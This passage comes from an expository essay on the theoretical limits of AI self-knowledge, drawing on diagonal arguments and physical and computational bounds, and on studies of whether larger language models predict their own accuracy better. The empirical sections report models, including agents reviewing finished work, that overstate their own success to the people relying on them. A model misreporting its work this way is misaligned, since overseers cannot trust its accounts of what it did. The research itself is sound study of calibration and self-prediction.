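The last line is the same as the row of state 2, but we can still find a missing function if f is allowed to jump. For example, f could be the threshold system's rule, which turns every probability up to 0.5 into 1 and every higher one into 0. This f turns the diagonal into 0 and 1, which is not one of the rows.

If f has to be continuous, however, it always has a fixed point, for the same reason that a gradual reaction allows a true announcement, so the diagonal argument gives no missing function. Some functions are still missing, since two rows can't include all the ways of assigning probabilities to two states. McCallum (2020), in *Brouwer Fixed Point Theorem as a Corollary of Lawvere*, proves a much more general result. Even with infinitely many states, a table whose rows vary continuously from state to state cannot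 include every continuous assignment of probabilities. Using probabilities therefore doesn't make the table complete. But unless the system's reaction has a jump in it, the missing functions are no longer tied to a system that defies its own forecasts.

A table can even include every function of a certain kind. Higuchi describes one whose states are sets of whole numbers, where each set serves as both a list of instructions and an input. The set {14, 98} encodes the instructions "always output 4" and "output 7 if the input contains both 1 and 2". Given {1}, it outputs {4}, and given {1, 2}, it outputs {4, 7}. Given itself, it outputs {4}, because it contains neither 1 nor 2.

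In this system, adding numbers to the input never removes a number from the output. Every function that obeys this rule and needs only finitely many input numbers to produce each output number has a row in the table. The diagonal argument yields no missing row among them, because every permitted f has a fixed point. Abramsky and Zvesper make the same point about logics without negation, where statements can accumulate but cannot be reversed.

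A chatbot isn't restricted in this way, since new information can easily make it withdraw an answer. Higuchi's example matters for Spivack's claim that his theorem applies to self-modelling systems "without exception". The theorem is true of Higuchi's table only if we count functions that no system of that kind could carry out, because the table already includes every function that such a system can. Anyone who calls a missing function a blind spot therefore has to say which functions the self-model was supposed to include.

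### Does scaling preserve the type?

The Reflective Fold Obstruction applies to scaling only if scaling preserves a system's semantic type. Spivack's post lists "scaling, adding parameters, additional training" as examples of type-preserving operations, but gives no evidence that they are. The theorem cannot provide that evidence, because it assumes that type is preserved.

Training can change some properties of a self-model. Suppose the three-state device lights its lamp in every state, so that its behaviour is 111 and none of the rows 101, 001 and 110 is correct. If training changes the middle entry of the first row from 0 to 1, that row becomes correct without any change of architecture. So training can remove the property that no state represents the whole device correctly. Semantic type may be different, but showing this for language models would require defining the type in terms of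 things researchers can measure, then checking that it stays the same as models grow.

Without such a definition, it is hard to say what would count against the claim. Suppose a larger model reported its internal states much more accurately. Spivack could say that the improvement took place within a type, but then we can learn little from a model's type about how accurate its self-model can be. Spivack could instead say that the model had undergone a fold, but then scaling produced a fold after all, unless something else about the new model did.

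The two theorems are also in some tension. Spivack writes that filling in the missing function would mean leaving the representational type, and that a self-model that captured everything would have to be of a higher type. But he also stresses that Representational Incompleteness holds for every parametric self-model, whatever types it uses. A system that moved to a new type and still had a parametric self-model would therefore have a new missing function. Such a fold would do no better than scaling, so the first theorem gives no reason to prefer a change of architecture to a larger model.

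Spivack's general picture holds in a weaker form. Spivack says in *Toward a New Science of Self-Referential Systems* that adding representational power creates new facts about the system for the self-model to capture. This is plausible. Adding the fourth state, for example, meant that every row needed another entry. Whether the self-model falls behind depends on how many of the new facts it gets right. The device with the same correct row in every state can grow to any size without falling behind, provided that each new state gets the correct row and each old row gets the correct new entries.

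### Are outside evaluators exempt?

According to the post on scaling, outside evaluators can sometimes see what a system misses about itself because "they are not subject to the same representational constraint on the diagonal." *Representational Incompleteness* seems to contradict this, since Spivack writes there that an AI system that "is given an external self-model" also has a diagonal that the self-model cannot reach.

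Yanofsky's more general theorem allows the rows and columns to stand for different things, so the rows can be the states of an evaluator and the columns the states of the system it is evaluating. If the evaluator has no more states than the system, some function is still missing from the table. An evaluator with three states has at most three rows, so it misses at least five of the eight possible functions on our three-state device, as the device itself does.

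An outside evaluator can escape the diagonal argument if it has enough states. For a three-state device, eight states would give it a row for each of the eight functions. For a ten-state device it would need 1,024, and the requirement doubles with each state added to the device. A self-model can't escape this way, because every state that adds a row also adds a column. An outside evaluator therefore has this advantage over a self-model only when it is large enough relative to the system.

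Evaluators can also hide their forecasts from a contrarian system, an advantage that has nothing to do with missing rows. To describe what a system does, an evaluator needs only the one row that matches its behaviour. For example, a bystander who has written 101 on a slip of paper has a one-row table that leaves out seven of the eight possible functions but correctly describes everything the device does.

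## Limits of size and computing time, from 1995

The diagonal argument leaves out how much memory a system has for its self-model and how long it takes to compute a forecast. Real systems have limited memory and time, and since 1995 physicists and computer scientists have studied how these limits affect self-knowledge. Scale matters more directly to these limits because a larger system usually has more memory and computing power.

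### A part that describes the whole

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, Breuer (1995) proved that an observer inside a system cannot distinguish all of that system's present states. The observer can be any part whose state records something about the whole, so the theorem covers self-models as well as people with instruments. It holds in both classical and quantum physics, whether or not chance affects how the system develops.

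Because the observer is part of the system, every state of the whole system includes a state of the observer. If two states of the whole system include the same observer state, the observer cannot distinguish them. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) states the theorem as the claim that at least one such pair always exists. Mayburov (2004) explains in *Information Systems Self-description and Quantum Measurement Problem* that this is because the observer has fewer degrees of freedom (quantities that can vary independently) than the whole system.

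One such pair would hardly matter, but there are usually far more. Suppose a system can be in 2¹⁰⁰ states (100 bits) and its self-model in 2¹⁰ (10 bits). Then, on average, 2⁹⁰ states of the system, more than a billion billion billion, share each state of the self-model.

| Whole system | Self-model | Bits left unspecified | Share left unspecified | States of the whole per self-model state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
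| 100 bits | 10 bits | 90 | 90% | 2⁹⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 100 bits | 900 | 90% | 2⁹⁰⁰ |
| 1,000 bits | 500 bits | 500 | 50% | 2⁵⁰⁰ |

If the system and its self-model both grow tenfold, the hidden amount grows from 90 bits to 900, but the hidden share stays at 90%. The share falls if the self-model grows faster than the rest of the system, as in the last row. Breuer's theorem implies only that something stays hidden as long as the whole system has more possible states than its self-model. It doesn't determine how much of the system's capacity goes to the self-model.

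The argument about microscopic states in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* relies on the same kind of counting. As with the diagonal argument, an outside observer with enough states can avoid this limit. For the smaller system, the observer needs at least 2¹⁰⁰ states.

### More capacity for the monitor

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) argue in *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* that a system cannot gain a complete self-model by enlarging the part that monitors the rest, or by adding another part to monitor the monitor.

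The argument is about a finite system that is assumed to interact with its surroundings only across a boundary, which can carry a limited number of bits. The system and its surroundings are also assumed not to be entangled, so each has its own definite state. To get meaningful information from the boundary, the system needs a reference frame, which is a physical standard like a metre stick for measuring length. The frame is part of the system, and building any frame of interest takes more bits than the frame can read.

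They argue that a system therefore cannot use a frame to work out that frame's size or what the frame would do with every possible input, because the frame doesn't have access to enough bits to count its own parts. The system also cannot use the frame to work out these facts about its other frames, and one component cannot work them out about another. A corollary is that the system will always receive some inputs it could not have predicted, however many frames or monitoring layers we add.

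For classical systems, Fields and colleagues get the same result from a theorem by Edward Moore, which shows that no finite series of tests can establish what a sealed box computes. A box that has given the expected output a thousand times might be built to do something else on the next trial.

These limits apply equally to outsiders. Fields and colleagues stress that self-models face the same restrictions as models of the environment, so their theorem does not show a special weakness in self-knowledge, and it no more makes self-knowledge hopeless than it does astronomy.

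They nevertheless conclude that self-knowledge is "fundamentally confabulatory", and expect neural networks to make up explanations of their own behaviour as people do. That goes beyond the theorem, which rules out complete self-knowledge but not accurate self-knowledge. They accept that systems can have and use rough self-models. In their proof of the corollary, the system and its surroundings move towards zero prediction error but cannot reach it, because at zero the two would be entangled and no longer count as separate systems.

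A larger monitor therefore still has an incomplete model of the rest of the system, but the proof does not rule out smaller errors.

### Questions about the answer itself

Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, derives a limit that does not come from a lack of space. He defines an inference device as anything that we can set up with a yes-or-no question and that then gives an answer. The setup can include any amount of data and any program. The device infers a quantity if, for each possible value, some setup guarantees a correct answer about whether the quantity has that value. For example, to infer whether tomorrow will be clear or cloudy, a device needs one setup that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be clear?" and another that guarantees a correct answer to "Will it be cloudy?"

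Suppose the quantity is the device's own answer. If we ask "Will your answer be yes?", the device is right whatever it answers. If we ask "Will your answer be no?", it is wrong whatever it answers, because "yes" would mean its answer was "no", and "no" would mean its answer was not "no". So no device can infer itself. As with a contrarian system, the forecast affects the event it predicts, but here the system doesn't have to be built to defy the forecast, because the forecast and the event are the same thing. The proof does not depend on assumptions about computing power or the laws of physics.

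*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, Wolpert's later account of the theory, uses Bob and Alice to illustrate a similar problem for two devices that try to infer each other. We ask Bob whether Alice is answering yes, and Alice whether Bob is answering no. If Bob is right, their answers match, and if Alice is right, their answers differ, so they cannot both be right. In general, two devices cannot infer each other if every setup of one is compatible with every setup of the other. Two AI systems that monitored each other under this condition could not both be infallible, whatever their size.

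They could still both be very reliable. Wolpert constructs an example in which each of two devices is right about the other almost all the time, because the combinations of setups that cause trouble are possible but rare. A stricter limit applies if the setups are statistically independent. If each device has two equally likely setups, and its accuracy is scored from 0 (guessing) to 1 (always right), the product of the two accuracies cannot exceed 1/4. The devices can reach this limit if each is always right on one of the two questions about the other's answer and guesses on the second.

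Making a device larger does not remove Wolpert's limit, because no device of any size can correctly answer "Will your answer be no?" But Wolpert also writes of such limits that "often they are not relevant", because we usually want a device to infer a particular set of quantities rather than every quantity. For example, someone deciding whether to trust a chatbot's account of how it handles pushback does not need it to answer "Will your answer be no?"

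### How soon a system can know its decision

Self-prediction also takes time. Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, models what he calls deciders as computer programs that take in a problem and answer yes or no. He proves one result for deciders with unlimited time and another for those with a deadline.

If deciders have unlimited time, no program can work out, for every decider and every problem, whether the decider will reach a decision and what it will be. This is Turing's halting problem applied to decisions, and no amount of computing power solves it. But the proof depends on deciders that might carry on forever, and real ones rarely can. In Lloyd's example, a dog that has not decided to flee by a certain point must fight.

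A deadline makes every decision computable. Suppose that a decider has T steps, and that silence after T steps counts as a no. A forecaster can then simply run the decider for T steps and read off the result. The difficulty is that the forecaster may finish too late to be useful. Lloyd shows that no general method can always finish within T steps, using a proof that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns devised in 1965:

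1. Number all the deciders that have this deadline, and suppose that some forecaster can work out within T steps what any of them will decide about any problem.
2. Use it to build a contrary decider. Given problem k, the contrary decider finds out what decider k will decide about problem k, and decides the opposite.
3. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrary decider also meets the deadline. It must therefore have a number of its own, say c.
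4. Given problem c, it has to decide the opposite of what it decides. This is impossible, so there is no such forecaster.

Lloyd extends the argument to deciders that receive their own description and answer questions about themselves. So in general, a decider takes at least as long to learn what it will decide as it does to make the decision.

Sung (2026) gives a more direct explanation in *Diagonalizing Through the ω-Chain*. Following an arbitrary program for T steps takes at least T steps, and reporting the result takes at least one more. Sung infers that no machine limited to T steps can decide whether it will itself stop within T steps. The argument assumes that the program's structure offers no shortcut, so the conclusion doesn't hold for every machine. For example, a program that prints "I will stop within 100 steps" and then stops correctly predicts its own behaviour well within that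 limit.

Lloyd himself gives a good example of a shortcut. For years he and his wife had lunch at the same restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu for a long time and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife always knew what he would order without having to simulate his brain, and Lloyd could have predicted it just as quickly from his own record of past lunches.

Nobody knows how common such shortcuts are. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, point out that Kepler's laws predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules. They conjecture, but could not prove, that most computer programs have no such shortcut, so a general-purpose computer can normally reproduce their outputs only by going through some version of their steps. Even if they are right, the conjecture is about reproducing outputs exactly, and a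 forecast of how often a chatbot gives in to pushback can be useful without predicting any conversation word for word.

Scaling does not remove Lloyd's general limit. If a computer becomes ten times as fast, it both makes and simulates its decisions ten times as fast, so the simulation still finishes last. In practice, the limit might matter more if larger models spend longer on their decisions. For example, a model that writes several pages of reasoning before it decides has much less computing available for a one-word forecast of the outcome than for the decision itself. But the limit might matter less if more capable models find more shortcuts. Lloyd notes that if we allow a forecaster to be wrong some of the time, better algorithms can achieve lower and lower failure rates, even for deciders with unlimited time.

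### A program that contains its own code

A program can still contain its own full source code. In his recursion theorem of 1938, the mathematician Stephen Kleene proved that for anything a program can do with the text of a program, there is a program that does it with its own text. Higuchi's example, a program that prints its own source, is a special case.

It may seem that a complete description would have to include a description of itself, which would include another description, and so on without end. The way out is to use the same words twice, once as an instruction and once as the material the instruction works on. Here is an instruction that does this:

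Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows the instruction will print the instruction exactly, including the part in quotation marks. A program can build its own text in the same way and then do something else with it, such as count its letters or run it.

This is consistent with Breuer's theorem because the code stays fixed while the program runs. Only the running state changes, such as the contents of the program's memory and the step it has reached. The size limit applies to how many states a self-model can distinguish, and a copy of the code doesn't need to distinguish any, because the code is the same in all of them. The 100-bit system could contain a perfect copy of its code, and each state of its self-model could still correspond to 2⁹⁰ states of the system. In a language model,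 the parameters roughly correspond to the code, and the activations are part of the running state.

Fields and colleagues cite Rice's theorem, which implies that no general procedure can work out from a program's text what function the program computes. Having its own code is therefore not enough for a program to forecast its own behaviour. It can run a copy of itself, but then the time limit applies again. If it always began by running a complete copy, it would never get any further, because the copy would begin by running another copy.

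The recursion theorem works for code of any length, so a system can still contain its own code as it grows, provided it has enough room.

### How small an accurate self-model can be

To predict behaviour, a self-model only needs to distinguish between states that lead to different behaviour. Imagine a 90-bit counter that adds one every second and returns to zero after its highest number. It lights a green lamp when the number is even and a red lamp when it is odd. The counter has 2⁹⁰ states, but a one-bit self-model can predict the lamps forever because the colour alternates. Each setting of that bit covers 2⁸⁹ states, and the differences between them never affect the lamps. A 900-bit counter would have vastly more states, but its lamps would be no harder to predict.

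Small differences can matter if the counter is wired differently. Suppose it lights the green lamp at one of its 2⁹⁰ numbers and the red lamp at all the others. To forecast exactly when the green lamp will light, the self-model has to track the whole count, which takes 90 bits. Yet a self-model that always predicts red will be wrong for only one second in about 39 billion billion years. Whether that is good enough depends on what the green lamp does. If it opens a dam, the self-model will fail to predict the only event that matters, even though its predictions are almost always right.

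How large a self-model must be therefore depends on how many differences in behaviour it has to track, and how exactly, rather than on how many states the system has. Scale can ease the size limit because a self-model that grows with the system can track more of the differences that affect behaviour, even as the number of hidden states rises.

Some important forecasts need little storage, including the one Llama got wrong about how it would respond to pushback. A whole number from 0 to 100 takes less than 7 bits, so a separate rate for each of the exam's 57 subjects would take fewer than 400 bits. Llama can store far more than that, so a lack of space doesn't explain why it answered 0. The time limit doesn't explain it either, because training could have stored the rates in advance, and Llama could then have reported them without simulating any of the conversations.

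## Do larger models know what they can answer? Tests from 2022

The proofs leave room for very accurate self-models, so only experiments can show whether larger models know themselves better. The view that they do owes a lot to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic. They tested whether models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters could tell which questions they would answer correctly. All four models had the same training setup, so size explains most of the differences between them, which is rarely true of the commercial releases that later studies compare.

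### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Discrimination is how well it assigns higher confidence to its right answers than to its wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

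Researchers usually measure discrimination with the AUROC. This is the probability that the model was more confident about a randomly chosen question it got right than about a randomly chosen question it got wrong, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. In this invented example, three models each answer seven questions out of ten correctly.

| Invented figures | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Overconfidence, in points | AUROC |
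|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% on all | 70% on all | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 95% on all | 90% on all | 23.5 | 1 |
| Model C | 80% on four, 60% on three | 80% on one, 60% on two | 0 | 0.62 |

Model B is badly overconfident, but anyone who knows how it assigns confidence can pick out every wrong answer. In real models, too, good calibration and good discrimination do not always go together. *System Switch* (2026) compared five models that all answered between 54% and 60% of 600 questions correctly, and their AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.89. The two most accurate models had the least informative confidence, and the best-calibrated models were only middling at discrimination.

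A model can also become better calibrated without learning anything about itself. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to every answer and gets half of them right. If a larger version also assigns 80% to every answer but gets 80% right, the overconfidence has disappeared only because the larger version is better at the subject.

### What improved with size in 2022

Kadavath and colleagues first tested models on multiple-choice questions. They compared the probability a model gave each option with how often options given that probability were correct. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases.

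The models then wrote their own answers. In a new prompt, each model judged whether one of its answers was true or false, and the probability it gave to "true" served as its confidence. Larger models were better at judging their answers on almost every task, from trivia to programming. The answers a model rated as probably true were also more accurate than its answers in general, and this gap widened with size. The ratings were poorly calibrated, and usually close to 50%, unless the prompt included worked examples.

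The improvement is more impressive than it looks, because larger models had to detect subtler mistakes in their own answers, while smaller models' answers were easier for every model to judge. But scores on the test also depend on knowledge of the world. A model that has learned who the third US president was can reject "James Monroe" no matter which model wrote it.

To test self-knowledge more directly, the researchers trained models to predict, before answering, whether they knew the answer. They sampled 30 answers to each of many trivia questions and finetuned the model to predict how often it would be right. The predictions responded sensibly to new information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dated from 2013, the largest model predicted an 18% chance that it knew the answer. Adding an article about Idaho's hall of fame to the prompt raised the prediction to 78%.

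The predictions carried over only partly to unfamiliar tasks, as these AUROC scores for the largest model show.

| Task | After training on trivia only | After training on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python code | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Calibration also got worse. After training on trivia alone, the model gave low probabilities to almost every story-completion question, including those it could answer. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.431, whereas a constant 50% would have scored 0.25. Discrimination on unfamiliar tasks generally improved with size, but even the largest model did much better on most of them after training on similar questions.

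One reason may be that this kind of training teaches a shortcut. Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten fairly small models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04, where 1 is perfect). Afterwards, a trained readout of their activations had a correlation of 0.73. The readout followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant ones it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured a single option. Models sometimes consistently favoured a wrong option, and on many such questions the trained confidence was far too high.

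When a model has learned more facts, its consistent answers are right more often, so consistency becomes a better guide to accuracy. A larger model could therefore get better at predicting its success without getting better at detecting its confident errors, which makes any trend with size harder to interpret.

### Newer releases and longer tasks

Kadavath and colleagues mostly studied models without assistant training and warned that it can disrupt calibration. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, tested assistants from the Llama, GPT and Claude families. Each model estimated its chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks, and separately attempted them. The researchers turned off extended reasoning because a model that reasons first can solve the task before it states its confidence.

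Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would succeed at from tasks they would fail, but more capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than less capable ones, and no less overconfident. Among Claude models, overconfidence fell steadily with capability, and the ability to distinguish these tasks appeared to improve. Most Claude models still scored lower on this ability, measured by AUROC, than several Llama and GPT models, so their improvement may partly be catching up.

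In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a success and charging $1 for a failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every contract would earn nothing on average, while one that accepted only those it could solve would earn 50 cents per contract offered. Over 512 sequences, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and accepted fewer contracts. By the fifth contract it was accepting about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

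Sonnet's AUROC did not improve during the game. Sonnet earned more because it became more selective. Any model that can discriminate at all benefits from this, because it drops the contracts it is least sure about. Every model predicted that it would succeed more than half the time, even after a run of contracts of which it could solve only half. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their forecasts, so their overconfidence cost them money.

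The third experiment used 499 multi-step software-engineering tasks. Ten models updated their forecasts after every action, with up to 70 actions per task. Only four of the ten were significantly better at discriminating after submitting their work than after their first action. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, but it also rose more slowly on tasks they went on to fail, so their AUROC improved at first and then fell below its starting level. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models with extended reasoning did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

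Agents can remain overconfident even after finishing a task. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) reports that a Gemini agent reviewing its completed work predicted a 77% success rate, when the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence but did not remove it.

Results for more recent models are better, at least on one narrow task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), models judged whether portraits were real and stated their confidence. Most of the models in the June 2026 group were overconfident, by as much as 29 points. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leaders in July, were nearly calibrated, and Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Discrimination, the gap between a model's average confidence when right and when wrong, also improved,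 from 7.8 points for the best June model to as much as 12.4 in July. That gap is still small for a user deciding which answers to check.

*Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026), a pilot with 108 questions per model, found that AUROC did not rise steadily with capability. GPT-5 had the highest AUROC (0.919), but GPT-4.1-nano (0.873) beat the larger GPT-4.1-mini (0.786), and GPT-5-nano had the lowest (0.644). One model's AUROC could not be calculated because it answered every question correctly, leaving no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. That model was underconfident, with an average confidence of 79%. As models improve, researchers will need harder questions to test whether the models can recognise the errors they still make.

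### Two games that do not ask for confidence

A model may say it is unsure only because people say such things in its training text. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) therefore uses a method from research on animals, which cannot describe their uncertainty but can decline a difficult trial.

In the Delegate Game, the model sees a question and either answers it or passes it to a teammate. The team's goal is to get as many questions right as possible. The prompt includes feedback on the teammate's answers to earlier questions, so the model can judge how good the teammate is. Ackerman had already tested the model on the same questions in a separate session. A model that can sense its own uncertainty should answer the questions it got right in that session and pass the ones it got wrong to the teammate.

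Many of the 17 models did this to some extent. Ackerman measured how closely the decisions followed the earlier results after controlling for other factors, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match. The highest score was 0.3. More recent models tended to score higher, and the trend was statistically significant on three of the four question sets. Where Ackerman could see the probabilities a model gave each option, the model's uncertainty in the earlier session predicted its decisions better than its earlier results did, with scores of up to nearly 0.5.

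Despite these abilities, only Claude Sonnet 3.5 raised the team's accuracy above that of its better member, by 5.4 points on one question set and 8.6 on another. Some models scored poorly for reasons that may have little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models, for instance, were nearly always too reluctant to delegate.

In the Second Chance Game, the model sees a question from the earlier session, along with a message that its previous answer was wrong and an instruction to choose a different one. The message doesn't include the previous answer, so the model has to work out what it would have said. Because models sometimes change their answers when only the wording of a prompt changes, Ackerman ran a second version with a message that the answer had been lost in transmission and a request to choose again. The score counts only the changes beyond those in this second version.

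More recent and larger models were again more likely to succeed, but even the best changed their answers at most half as much as they should have. A model could also change more answers without any self-modelling, by guessing, picking implausible options or answering more randomly. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini improved on both multiple-choice sets in ways that none of these strategies could explain. GPT-4o Mini is small, but it passed where some much larger models did not, which supports Ackerman's suspicion that training matters as well as scale.

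Models that did well at one game often did not do well at the other. Ackerman explains this by noting that people can be confident they know something without being able to say what it is, as when a word is on the tip of the tongue. The Delegate Game requires only a sense of how certain the answer is, whereas the Second Chance Game requires the answer itself. If these are separate skills, a model's improvement at judging its certainty is weak evidence that it can predict its other behaviour, such as how it will respond to pushback.

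*Knowing Without Naming* (Xia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models have anything like the tip-of-the-tongue state. When given a definition of "unilateralism", Qwen2.5-72B answered "isolationism" in all 21 attempts. It could still pick the right word from four options, and when it was told that the word began with "u", it gave the right answer 20 times out of 20. But when the researchers rejected its wrong answer and asked about its state, it replied that it did not know the word.

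Across six models, the larger ones had fewer failures when naming words. But the models' stated confidence separated failures from successes no better than chance. Several signals that Xia and colleagues computed from the models did separate them, and the team could read two of these signals before the model produced any output. This blind spot is therefore avoidable, because the models contain information that their self-reports leave out.

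### Reading the question instead of oneself

A model may base a prediction that it will fail on how hard the question looks, which another model could judge just as well. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make a general form of this objection in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, arguing that a successful self-report is not evidence of introspection if the input alone could have produced it. They re-examined an experiment in which models predicted labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input did about as well. Singh and colleagues did not test question difficulty, but their argument clearly applies to it.

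Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, did test this by asking 20 models whether they could solve nearly 5,000 problems from six benchmarks. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said they could answer. When one model said it could solve a problem and another said it could not, the more confident model was no more likely to be the one that succeeded, after adjusting for differences in overall accuracy. For example, Claude's self-assessments matched Gemini's performance as well as they matched Claude's own.

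The apparent exception in mathematics came from reasoning models. When asked whether they could solve a problem, they tried to solve it, so they could answer without any prior knowledge of their abilities.

The objection doesn't make the forecasts less accurate. A model that correctly predicts its own failure has one fewer blind spot, even if it inferred this from the question. But the objection changes what we should expect from scale, because a larger model that judges difficulty better will predict its failures on hard questions better, and may be no better at predicting behaviour peculiar to itself.

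In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence reflects more than a question's general difficulty. They trained two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, on different text, and examined trivia questions that only one of them got right. If confidence depended only on general difficulty, each model should have been as confident on the questions only the other got right as on those only it got right.

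| | 650 questions that only A got right | 826 questions that only B got right |
|---|---|---|
| A's average confidence that it knew | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average confidence that it knew | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was about six points more confident about the questions only it could answer. This suggests that the predictions contain a little information about the particular model. Moran and Whiting could easily have missed a difference of this size, since a yes-or-no answer hides small changes in confidence. Their models also had not been specially trained to predict their own success.

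Ackerman controlled for difficulty statistically, using each question's topic, length, proportion of non-letter characters and, where available, human difficulty ratings. For some models, the controls also included the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. Uncertainty still predicted delegation, but the difficulty cues often predicted it just as well or better. Some cues misled the models, and several delegated more of the factual questions with numerical answers even though they were better than average at those. Such controls cover only the cues a researcher thinks of, so some of the remaining link between uncertainty and delegation may still come from the question.

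These studies may disagree partly because models often succeed and fail on the same questions. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions, which can hide what a model knows specifically about itself. On the remaining questions, a model's activations predicted its own success slightly better than another model's activations did, though not in mathematics. Together with the word-naming results, this suggests that models hold some information about their own factual knowledge that they don't use when asked.

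Repeating the same task removes differences in difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) did this with a 7-billion-parameter agent in a simulated household. The agent's confidence in the first few steps separated the tasks it tended to complete from those it tended to fail, with an AUROC of 0.825. But across repeated attempts at the same task, its early confidence barely distinguished successes from failures (AUROC 0.529).

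That low score doesn't prove the agent has a blind spot. Two attempts at the same task can turn out differently because of random choices the agent hasn't made yet, which no self-model could foresee. Later forecasts are a fairer test because the agent has made some of those choices by then. Over all steps, the agent's confidence reached an AUROC of 0.651 within tasks, while a rule based only on the number of steps taken so far reached 0.750.

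## Does a model predict itself better than another model can? Tests from 2024

A larger model may predict itself better simply because it is better at prediction in general, including at predicting other models. To test whether a model knows something particular to itself, researchers measure its self-advantage, which is how much better it predicts its own behaviour than a comparison predictor does, or than it predicts the behaviour of other models. A self-advantage is evidence of privileged access, which is information a system has about itself that an outside observer with the same evidence lacks.

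The invented figures below are for a smaller model and two larger ones. Each has a comparison model trained on the same examples of its behaviour.

| Invented figures | Smaller model | Larger model X | Larger model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at predicting itself | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| Comparison model's accuracy at predicting it | 35% | 58% | 45% |
| Self-advantage, in points | 5 | 2 | 15 |

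X and Y predict themselves equally well, so they have the same number of blind spots on these questions. But another model can predict nearly everything X gets right about itself, and X's self-advantage is lower than the smaller model's. Only Y seems to have gained much self-knowledge from being scaled up.

A weak comparison predictor makes any model's advantage at predicting itself look large. A model that gives nearly the same reply to everything is easier to predict than other models, so it will predict itself better than it predicts them even without privileged access. Researchers can guard against both problems by having two models predict themselves and each other.

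In 2024, Laine, Chughtai and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances. One task asks a model to predict pieces of its own output. GPT-4o scored 0.26 on this task when Binder and colleagues ran it, compared with 0.47 on the whole dataset. Another task describes a situation in which two rules apply equally well and asks which one the model would follow. According to Lindsey, every model that Laine and colleagues tested did only marginally better than chance on this task, which leaves little room for a trend with model size. Neither task compares a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it, so the scores can't show whether a model has an advantage in predicting itself.

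### Training models to predict themselves

Binder and colleagues measured self-advantage using questions about small features of a response, such as its second letter. They recorded how GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 70B responded to prompts, then finetuned each model on about 30,000 questions and answers about its own responses. They trained the models on six sets of prompts, including Wikipedia sentences to complete and lists of countries to continue, and tested them on six others, including unfinished stories and lists of animals. The models had to answer immediately, because a model that could first write out its response, such as "Togo", would only need to read off the second letter.

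Before finetuning, the models did no better, or barely better, than always guessing the most common answer. Finetuning raised accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. Part of this gain may come from the models refusing less often, since they refused about half the questions before finetuning and Binder and colleagues scored a refusal as wrong.

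They then finetuned other models on the same examples, so that GPT-4o, for instance, studied as many of Llama's responses as Llama had.

| Model predicted | Its own accuracy | Comparison model's accuracy | Self-advantage, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) | 16.7 |
| GPT-4 | 48.6% | 34.9% (GPT-4o) | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) | 12.8 |

Llama and GPT-4o each predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did, so a difference in general ability can't explain both results. More examples didn't close the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples. Telling GPT-4o that it was predicting "another model", rather than asking what "you" would do, raised its accuracy at predicting GPT-4 by less than one percentage point.

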